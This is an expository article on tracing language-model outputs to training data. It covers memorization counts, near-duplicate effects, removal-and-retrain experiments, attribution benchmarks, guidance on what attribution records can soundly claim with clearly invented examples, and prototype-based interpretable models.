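Barmina and colleagues counted how often passages reproduced by three open models occurred in the training data. The models were Comma, OLMo 3 32B and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mainly on Danish text. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 training documents and generated ten continuations per document. Between 9.0% and 13.6% of the continuations contained a span of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data. They took the longest matching span in each of these continuations and counted how often its first 50 tokens occurred in the corpus.

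| Model and corpus searched | Once | 2–9 times | 10–99 times | 100 times or more | Whole span occurs once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 19% | 24% | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword (Danish) | 22% | 48% | 22% | 8% | 50% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 1% | 28% | 24% | 46% | 5% |

For Comma and OLMo 3, at least 40% of the reproduced spans began with text that occurred 100 or more times, so a list of ten documents would omit most of those copies. But about a fifth of Comma's spans, or roughly 260 of the 10,000 continuations, began with text that occurred only once, so the search found only one exact source. High counts are less common for Dynaword, perhaps because it has only 6.8 billion tokens, compared with about 6 trillion in Dolma 3.

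The last column shows that searching for the longest match can make a passage seem more unusual than it is. For Comma, 44% of the whole spans occurred once, but only 19% of their 50-token openings did. So in about a quarter of cases, the full match appeared in only one document, but its opening also appeared in others.

The counts are high partly because a model usually learns too little from a single copy of a passage to recite it. At the rates that Banaei and colleagues measured for scientific papers, one copy would add roughly 1 nat over 50 tokens, and 32 copies would add about 36. Reciting 50 tokens took about 34 nats in the earlier example, or around 30 copies at these rates. This estimate is rough because it applies averages from a small model to passages that may be much easier or harder to learn.

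The other reason is that models tend to reproduce texts that people copy. When the models in the June study wrote without a prompt, their longest matches were mostly licenses, code, templates and formulaic notices. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found many memorized licenses and other boilerplate in OLMo 2 1B.

The counts include every occurrence of a passage, so they can exceed the number of distinct documents that contain it. One document can repeat a passage, and many of the copies in Dolma 3 are in neighboring documents that are nearly identical. A model can also train on the same occurrence more than once. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a dataset of about 464 billion, so it processed the average passage about four times.

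Knowing which document supplied the prompt isn't enough to identify the source of a match. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of the continuations reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document, so most of the long matches came from other documents. When Barmina and colleagues used everyday sentences as prompts, fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a long match. They tested models without chat training, so chatbots may behave differently, but a search for long matches would probably find nothing in most ordinary answers.

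### Altered copies

All these counts leave out altered copies, which the earlier experiments with invented passages in books showed also help a model memorize a text. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much each altered copy contributes to memorization. They continued training four small models on data that included invented 100-token passages and altered copies of each, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

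For memorization, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and one with half its tokens replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. In one model, a copy with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens was worth 0.83. The model could therefore assemble a passage from fragments, which the researchers call mosaic memory.

Altered copies of a sequence may often outnumber exact ones. In SlimPajama, a training corpus from which near-identical documents had been removed, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 with about 10% of the text edited. If each altered copy contributed 0.6 times as much as an exact copy and the effects add up, the altered copies would contribute as much as 1,800 exact ones. A search for the exact sequence would then miss most of the support, because it would find only the 1,000 exact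 copies.

Near-duplicates make exact-match searches less reliable for identifying a source. A passage that occurs verbatim only once in Common Pile may also appear there in dozens of slightly different versions, so the model might have reproduced it even without the document that matches exactly. A search can also find no match when the model learned the passage from several near-copies, because each may differ from the output by a few words.

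The results are mainly about wording. When tokens in a copy were replaced, the copy was only slightly more effective if the replacements preserved the meaning than if they were random, and paraphrases seemed to help mostly because they shared words with the original. But paraphrases can still teach a fact, as Chang and colleagues found with their invented passages. Searching for shared words may therefore be more useful for tracing a recited passage than for tracing a claim.

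### Completing a text after its removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested what happens when the exact copies are missing. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They looked for training documents where a model, given the first 25 tokens, could reproduce the next 25 word for word. The model with 1.6 billion weights did this for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch.

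The new models could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted sequences. One was a question about the origins, crest and coat of arms of the McSweeney family, in wording that a genealogy website also used for other surnames. The researchers took a random selection of the sequences the models could still complete, searched for similar texts, and found near-duplicates of each one in the original data.

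They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. This removed about 31% of the corpus, and the new model completed only about 1% of the sequences. Many of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Losing so much other text may have contributed to the drop, but the result is consistent with near-duplicates having supported most of the surviving completions.

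For the 40%, a search would have found exact copies that the model didn't need to produce the completion. For the other 60%, the exact copies together probably contained a removal set, though training randomness may have caused some of these completions to disappear. Like the earlier removal experiments, this one doesn't show whether any single document was necessary.

A failed search doesn't rule out a source. The retrained models could produce 50-token sequences that a search of their own training data would not find in full. In a second experiment, the researchers hid a source from such searches. They took passages published too recently for the models to have seen, made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, and fine-tuned models on the copies. In one test, they replaced every second token in each copy with a random one, so that no copy contained two consecutive tokens of the original except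 by chance. Even then, a model with only 500 million weights learned to complete the original passage word for word.

Someone would have to construct such data on purpose, and Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found nothing comparable in ordinary web text. Even for ordinary text, "no exact match" means only that the corpus doesn't contain those words in that order.

### Finding the source of a paraphrased claim

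When a model states a fact in its own words, a search has to compare meaning as well as wording. *DataDignity* tests this with a benchmark called FakeWiki. Three language models wrote encyclopedia articles about invented people, places, events and concepts, and 3,537 articles remained after near-duplicates and those that seemed to describe something real were removed.

For each article, they also made paraphrases, new texts that placed the same facts in a different context, and decoys called anti-documents. A decoy keeps the original's subject and style and much of its wording, but omits or changes the facts needed to answer the test questions. For an article about an invented lighthouse, a decoy might keep the name and location but change the year it opened. A method that only looks for similar texts is likely to rank the decoy highly.

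The researchers further trained nine language models on the articles and their variants, then asked five questions about each article. They asked each question plainly and in four disguised forms, such as inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. Each attribution method ranked the documents using the model's response and, in some cases, the question. A method succeeded if its top ten included the original article or a version with the same facts.

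| Method | Success rate in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Best of eleven text-search methods | 37.3% |
| SteerFuse | 42.3% |
| ScoringModel | 52.2% |

SteerFuse combines a text search with a comparison between the response and the model's internal representation of each document. ScoringModel learns to match responses to documents from examples with known sources, which include decoys as wrong answers. Its test articles were not among those examples, but an auditor of an ordinary model would have no known sources to train it on.

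Even the best method failed to find a supporting document almost half the time. The averages include the disguised questions, which made the search harder, but the collection was tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. Searching billions of documents would mean ruling out far more similar texts.

The researchers describe their task as operational, meaning that it aims to give an auditor a short list of documents to inspect. They say influence methods address a separate, causal question, and they caution that a high rank is not a definitive causal finding. FakeWiki illustrates the difference because each fact appears in an original article and in other versions, so the model may not have needed the document that ranks first. The decoys were also in the training data. If a model gives the wrong opening year for the lighthouse because it learned the year from a decoy, the benchmark still counts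 the decoy as the wrong source.

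## What an attribution record can state

An attribution record is a stored statement that links a model's output to particular training documents, with the evidence for the link. Its readers, such as a publisher, a court or the model's developer, may not know how the search worked, so its author must claim only what the evidence supports. *DataDignity* warns against reading too much into a high rank, and the same warning applies to other kinds of evidence. The table gives the strongest statement that each kind supports and a similar one that goes too far.

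| Evidence | Supported statement | Unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|
| Text match, read in context | This document states the claim. | The model learned the claim from this document. |
| Search without a match | These words do not appear in the part of the corpus we searched. | No training document supports the claim. |
| Similarity search | According to this embedding model, these passages are among the closest in meaning to the output. | These passages influenced the output. |
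| Recitation of a long training passage | The model's weights encode this passage. | The model memorized the passage from this page. |
| Influence score | By this method, one more copy of this document would raise the claim's log-probability by about 0.02 nats. | Without this document, the model would not make the claim. |
| Retraining on random subsets | Models trained with this document predicted the text better, on average, than models trained without it. | A model trained on the whole corpus depends on this document. |
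| Retraining without a set; the claim weakens | Without this set, the claim's average probability fell from 60% to 10% over five runs. | The model needed every document in the set. |
| Retraining without a set; the claim survives | The rest of the corpus was enough for the model to make the claim. | The documents in the set had no effect. |
| Insertion of new documents | These documents were enough to teach this model the claim. | Other models learned the claim from pages like these. |

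An attribution record can include both the fact that a page contains a claim and the fact that the page has a high influence score for that claim. Together, these facts don't show that the page taught the model the claim. For example, a page that states that Paris is the capital of France may have a high score for that claim because of other sentences on the page.

### What to include

A record starts with the prompt, the exact words that complete the claim (not the whole response around them), and the probability the model gave those words. It also needs the threshold for saying that the model makes the claim.

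The record can also state the unit of attribution, which may be a single document or a group of near-duplicates. Someone who tests only single pages could miss the effect of a news report that forty websites carry.

The record should give the share of the corpus that the search covered, since a small sample can easily miss the only source of an obscure fact. It should also list the stages of training searched. A search of the pretraining corpus alone will miss an answer the model learned later, from examples its developer wrote to turn it into a chatbot.

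The record should name the method and give its settings. For an influence score, these include the damping, the layers covered, and whether the scores are in nats. For a text search, the main setting is how many altered words a match may contain. The record should also list any other methods tried, because methods often disagree.

If the record lists a few influential documents, it should also give their share of the total estimated positive influence. For example, if the positive scores of all the documents searched add up to 2.5 nats and the ten listed documents contribute 0.05 nats, the list covers 2%. The percentage is only a rough guide, but it keeps readers from mistaking ten documents for the whole explanation.

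The record should also give the smallest removal set anyone has found, labeled as an upper bound, and indicate whether retraining confirmed it. If the author retrained a smaller model instead, the record should include that too. It should also include the variation between runs on the same data, so that readers can tell how small an effect the test could have detected.

The last entry is the unexplained remainder. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, models retrained without the listed documents give it 30%, and the model gives "Paris" 1% when the question is about an invented country. The total gain over the invented country and the part that disappears with the listed documents are:

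total: ln(0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 4.5 nats

lost without the listed documents: ln(0.90 / 0.30) ≈ 1.1 nats

The remaining 3.4 nats don't depend on the listed documents. They may come from other pages that state the fact, from indirect hints, or from general knowledge about countries. Even when the remainder is large, the listed documents could have been enough to teach the claim on their own, because other sources may support the same claim.

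### Three invented examples

The records below are invented, including the people, pages and numbers. In the first, a sailing club's web page repeats the same safety notice under each of 40 race dates, and a model recites the notice word for word. The second is about the capital of France. The third is about Edda Korvin, an obscure botanist whose birthplace appears on twelve pages, nine of which copy the same biography. The model counts as making a claim if it gives the claim a probability above 50%.

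| Field | Recited notice | Capital of France | Botanist's birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output measured | 60-token notice, after the 50 tokens before it | "Paris", after "The capital city of France is" | "Graz", after "The botanist Edda Korvin was born in" |
| Average probability, five runs | 55% | 97% | 62% |
| Unit | Page | Group of near-duplicate pages | Page and group |
| Share of corpus searched | All | 10% | All |
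| Training stages | Pretraining and chat training | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Method | Search for exact and altered copies | Text search and EK-FAC | Text search and EK-FAC |
| Supporting documents found | 1 page | 8,200 groups | 12 pages in 4 groups |
| Documents listed | The page | 10 highest-scoring pages | All 12 pages |
| Estimated positive influence covered | Not measured | 0.4% | 46% |
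| Smallest removal set found | 1 page | None | 12 pages |
| Average probability without the listed documents, five runs | Below one in a quadrillion | 97% | 4% |
| Variation between runs | 52–58% with the page | Standard deviation of 1 point | 53–71% with the pages, 2–7% without |
| Unexplained remainder | None detected | Almost all of the gain | 0.7 of 3.4 nats |

For the recited notice, the author can write, "In all five comparisons, the model recited this notice only if its training data included this page." The page was necessary for the recitation, and because the search found no other copy, it was also sufficient together with the rest of the corpus. The author should not write, "The model knows the club's safety rules only because of this page." Other pages may explain the same rules in different words, and the test measured only whether the model recited the notice's wording.

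Even in this simple case, the result depends on the choice of unit. The page was necessary, but if the author had deleted the 40 copies of the notice one at a time, no single copy would have been necessary.

For the claim that Paris is the capital of France, an attribution record can state, "At least 8,200 groups of pages state this claim. Leaving out the ten pages with the highest influence scores made no measurable difference." With five runs in each group and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the test would probably have detected a fall of two points. The record cannot state that the model learned the claim from these ten pages. It also cannot state that no single page could have taught the model the claim, because nobody trained a model with one such page and none of the others.

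For the botanist, the author can write, "When we left out all twelve pages that state the birthplace, the average probability of 'Graz' fell from 62% to 4%." When the author left out only the nine copies of the biography, the average fell to 55%, with individual runs between 44% and 66%. These results overlap with those from the full corpus, so the author can't say that the biography was necessary or that the model took the birthplace from it. The author also tested only one smaller set, so the smallest removal set could have far fewer than twelve pages, and the author can't say that the model needed all twelve.

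Deleting the twelve pages also removed most mentions of Korvin's name. The model may have given "Graz" a lower probability partly because it had few examples of her name left to learn from. Someone could check this by deleting only the sentences about her birthplace and retraining the model, but the record would then be about sentences rather than documents.

### When no document was necessary

The record about Paris is of little use to someone who wants to know which page caused an output, because removing all ten pages it lists from the training data would not change the answer. One could reasonably ask whether such a record is worth paying for.

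An attribution record can help a developer decide how to correct a model's claim. Suppose a model states a dangerous drug dose, and the record shows that removing the ten highest-scoring pages from the training data didn't eliminate the claim. The developer might then look for a larger set to delete, add pages that give the correct dose, or block the answer when people ask for it. If the record instead listed twelve pages whose removal was confirmed to eliminate the claim, the developer could delete those twelve, even without knowing which mattered most.

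Negative findings are also useful in disputes. If a publisher says that a model makes a claim only because it trained on the publisher's site, the developer can test this by retraining without the site. If every retrained model still makes the claim, the developer can reject the publisher's statement, at least for that model and training process. The result doesn't settle whether the site contributed to the claim or whether the publisher should be paid.

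However, failing to find a necessary document doesn't show that none exists. The record about Paris includes a retraining test that could have detected a small fall. If the author had searched only 10% of the corpus and found no page with a high score, they could state only that the search had found no dominant document. Such a record may be of little use, and its author should say so instead of presenting an inconclusive search as evidence of broad support.

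### Short lists that look complete

Conversely, readers may trust a list too much. A person can't read ten thousand documents, so most explanations show only a few of the highest-ranked ones. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, January 2026) examines how well such selections represent the output they are supposed to explain.

They fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights on a large set of instructions. They then took 1,000 test examples and selected documents for each from a sample of about 86,600 training examples. To score a selection, they combined the gradients of its documents to approximate the gradient g of the test example:

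relevance = 10 log₁₀ (average ‖g‖² / average ‖g − Σ tᵢgᵢ‖²)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of a selected document and tᵢ is its weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The score is in decibels. A score of 0 means the selection does no better than using zero as the approximation, and a negative score means it does worse.

| How the ten documents were chosen | Relevance (decibels) |
|---|---|
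| Highest influence, by two methods | −22.9 and −22.3 |
| At random | −2.6 |
| Lowest influence, by either method | −0.1 |
| Highest BM25 score | 22.2 |
| High BM25 score and broad coverage | 30.0 |

For the most influential documents, the error in the approximate gradient was typically 13 or 14 times as long as the true gradient. Schoenegger and Roth cite earlier findings that lists of the most influential documents tend to contain unusual examples that rank highly for many different outputs, and examples that largely repeat one another. In one of their own cases, a top-five list included several very similar prompts, so a reader could count five pieces of evidence when there was closer to one.

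The scores need careful interpretation because the weights must add up to 1. If all the selected documents have large gradients, no choice of weights can shrink them enough to match a small one. If they all have tiny gradients, the approximation is close to zero whatever the documents are about. This probably helps explain why the least influential documents scored higher than random ones, although a reader would learn very little from a list of them. Schoenegger and Roth explain the result differently, saying that leaving these documents out would change the model's prediction least.

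They also checked the scores by training each model for one more step on the selected documents. When a selection scored above 0, training on it usually raised the probability of the original output more than training on random documents did. Below 0, the score was almost useless for predicting the effect. They warn that relevance is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The documents that BM25 found resembled the test examples but may have had little influence during training.

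Different summaries of the same list can also give different impressions. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked models a question and then asked for the probability that their answer was correct. For each response, they used BM25 to find ten training examples similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability. They searched the pretraining data and later training data separately, then estimated each example's influence on the stated confidence.

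In more than half of the cases, the most influential example for OLMo2-13B came from pretraining text about confidence. This suggests that the model had learned how people express confidence without connecting it to the subject of the question. Yet the ten examples about the subject had more influence on average than the ten about confidence. But when Xia and colleagues compared the examples in pairs, those about the subject scored higher in only about 44% of comparisons.

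All three summaries use the same scores, so an author could support either conclusion by choosing which summary to report. Xia and colleagues conclude that relying only on the most influential examples can mislead. They use their measure to describe a model's general behavior, not to explain single answers. They estimated influence only for examples that BM25 retrieved, so none of the summaries covers the whole corpus.

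The stage of training also mattered. For OLMo2-7B, the examples about the subject won 1.12 comparisons for every one they lost when they came from pretraining data, and 1.72 when they came from later training. A record that covered only pretraining would have left out the stronger result.

A short list of documents is safer if its coverage appears next to it. For the capital of France, the heading could be "Ten of at least 8,200 groups of pages that state or may affect this claim, with 0.4% of the estimated influence". That heading still wouldn't separate pages that state the claim from pages that influence it, and some of the ten groups may not state it. It would be clearer to give one list of supporting documents, with a single example from each group of near-duplicates, and another of documents with high influence scores.

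### Models built to show their sources

All of these methods are meant to explain a model after it has been trained in the usual way. Another approach is to design the model so that its predictions pass through parts a person can inspect. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with an architecture called PRISM.

An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and calculates a score for every possible next token from it. PRISM first splits the hidden state into a few learned patterns, called prototypes, and a remainder. The scores are:

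scores = W r + Σ aᵢ (W pᵢ)

pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is how strongly the text activates it, r is the remainder, and W converts the prototypes and the remainder into token scores. The largest model has 1.6 billion weights. Its main version has 16,384 prototypes and uses at most 32 for each token. Training pulls each prototype toward the hidden states of training text, so a user can look up the passages that activate it most.

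The first part of this link is exact, because the scores are the sum of the prototypes' contributions and the remainder. Changing a prototype also changes the output. Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and lowered the average rating for such content from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no measurable loss in text quality.

The second part, which links a prototype to training passages, is weaker. It shows which passages activate the prototype, but not whether the model would have learned the prototype or made the claim without them. Ley and colleagues overstate the effect on documents when they describe suppression as effectively removing the impact of subsets of the training data. The rest of the model also learned from those documents, and many other documents helped shape the same prototypes.

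Prototypes can also be too general to explain a fact. One prototype completes place names and activates strongly on the training passage "The Riverwalk in San". The tokens it favors most are, in order, Francisco, Diego, Antonio, Jose and Bernardino. It therefore helps explain why the model names a city that begins with "San", but something else, possibly another prototype or the remainder, has to make "Antonio" the most likely answer. The remainder has no readable explanation, but it can matter a good deal. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, removing it cut the typical probability of the correct next token by almost half.

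On the children's stories, a version of PRISM that calculates influence scores only for the prototypes was also 470 times faster than EK-FAC, and its rankings overlapped with EK-FAC's. Ley and colleagues treat EK-FAC as a reference, not as ground truth. They leave attribution to whole documents and further comparisons with retraining for future work. They expect memorized text to draw on a few sources and more general knowledge to draw on many, so even a fully developed version might return a very long list for the claim about Paris.

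*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a larger model from Guide Labs, where some of PRISM's developers also work. The model was trained to route its predictions through concepts that people can recognize, such as a topic or a tone. As with PRISM's prototypes, the concepts' contributions plus a remainder add up exactly to each token's score.

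Steerling links a passage it has written to training data by searching for similar embeddings. The system averages the model's internal representation of the passage, and a small network converts the average into the format used by a separate embedding model. That embedding model has already processed about 11 billion passages of training text, and the search returns the ones with the most similar embeddings.

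Madsen and colleagues state that these links show similarity, not causation. But elsewhere they introduce the feature with the questions "Where is the output coming from?" and which training examples are "most influential", which can't be answered from similarity. They also argue that the similarity is meaningful if it comes from the same representation the model uses to make predictions. Steerling only partly meets this condition, because the stored embeddings come from the other model.

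The only accuracy figure reported for the search comes from a test with 1,000 passages from the index, in which the search returned the passage itself among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the fast search rarely misses an exact match. It doesn't test the conversion from Steerling's own representation, or whether the returned passages had any effect on the output. For a sentence about the capital of France, someone writing a record could say that the returned passages were among the closest of 11 billion, but not that Steerling got the fact from them.

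With either design, an attribution record still needs to state how many documents a claim depends on. That number depends mostly on what the corpus contains and how the model learned from it, and a clearer view of the final prediction changes neither. Ley and colleagues mention other designs that give each source its own set of weights, so a developer can switch a source off after training. Removal tests could then take far less compute than retraining, but switching off one source still wouldn't stop the model from making a claim that other sources are enough to support.
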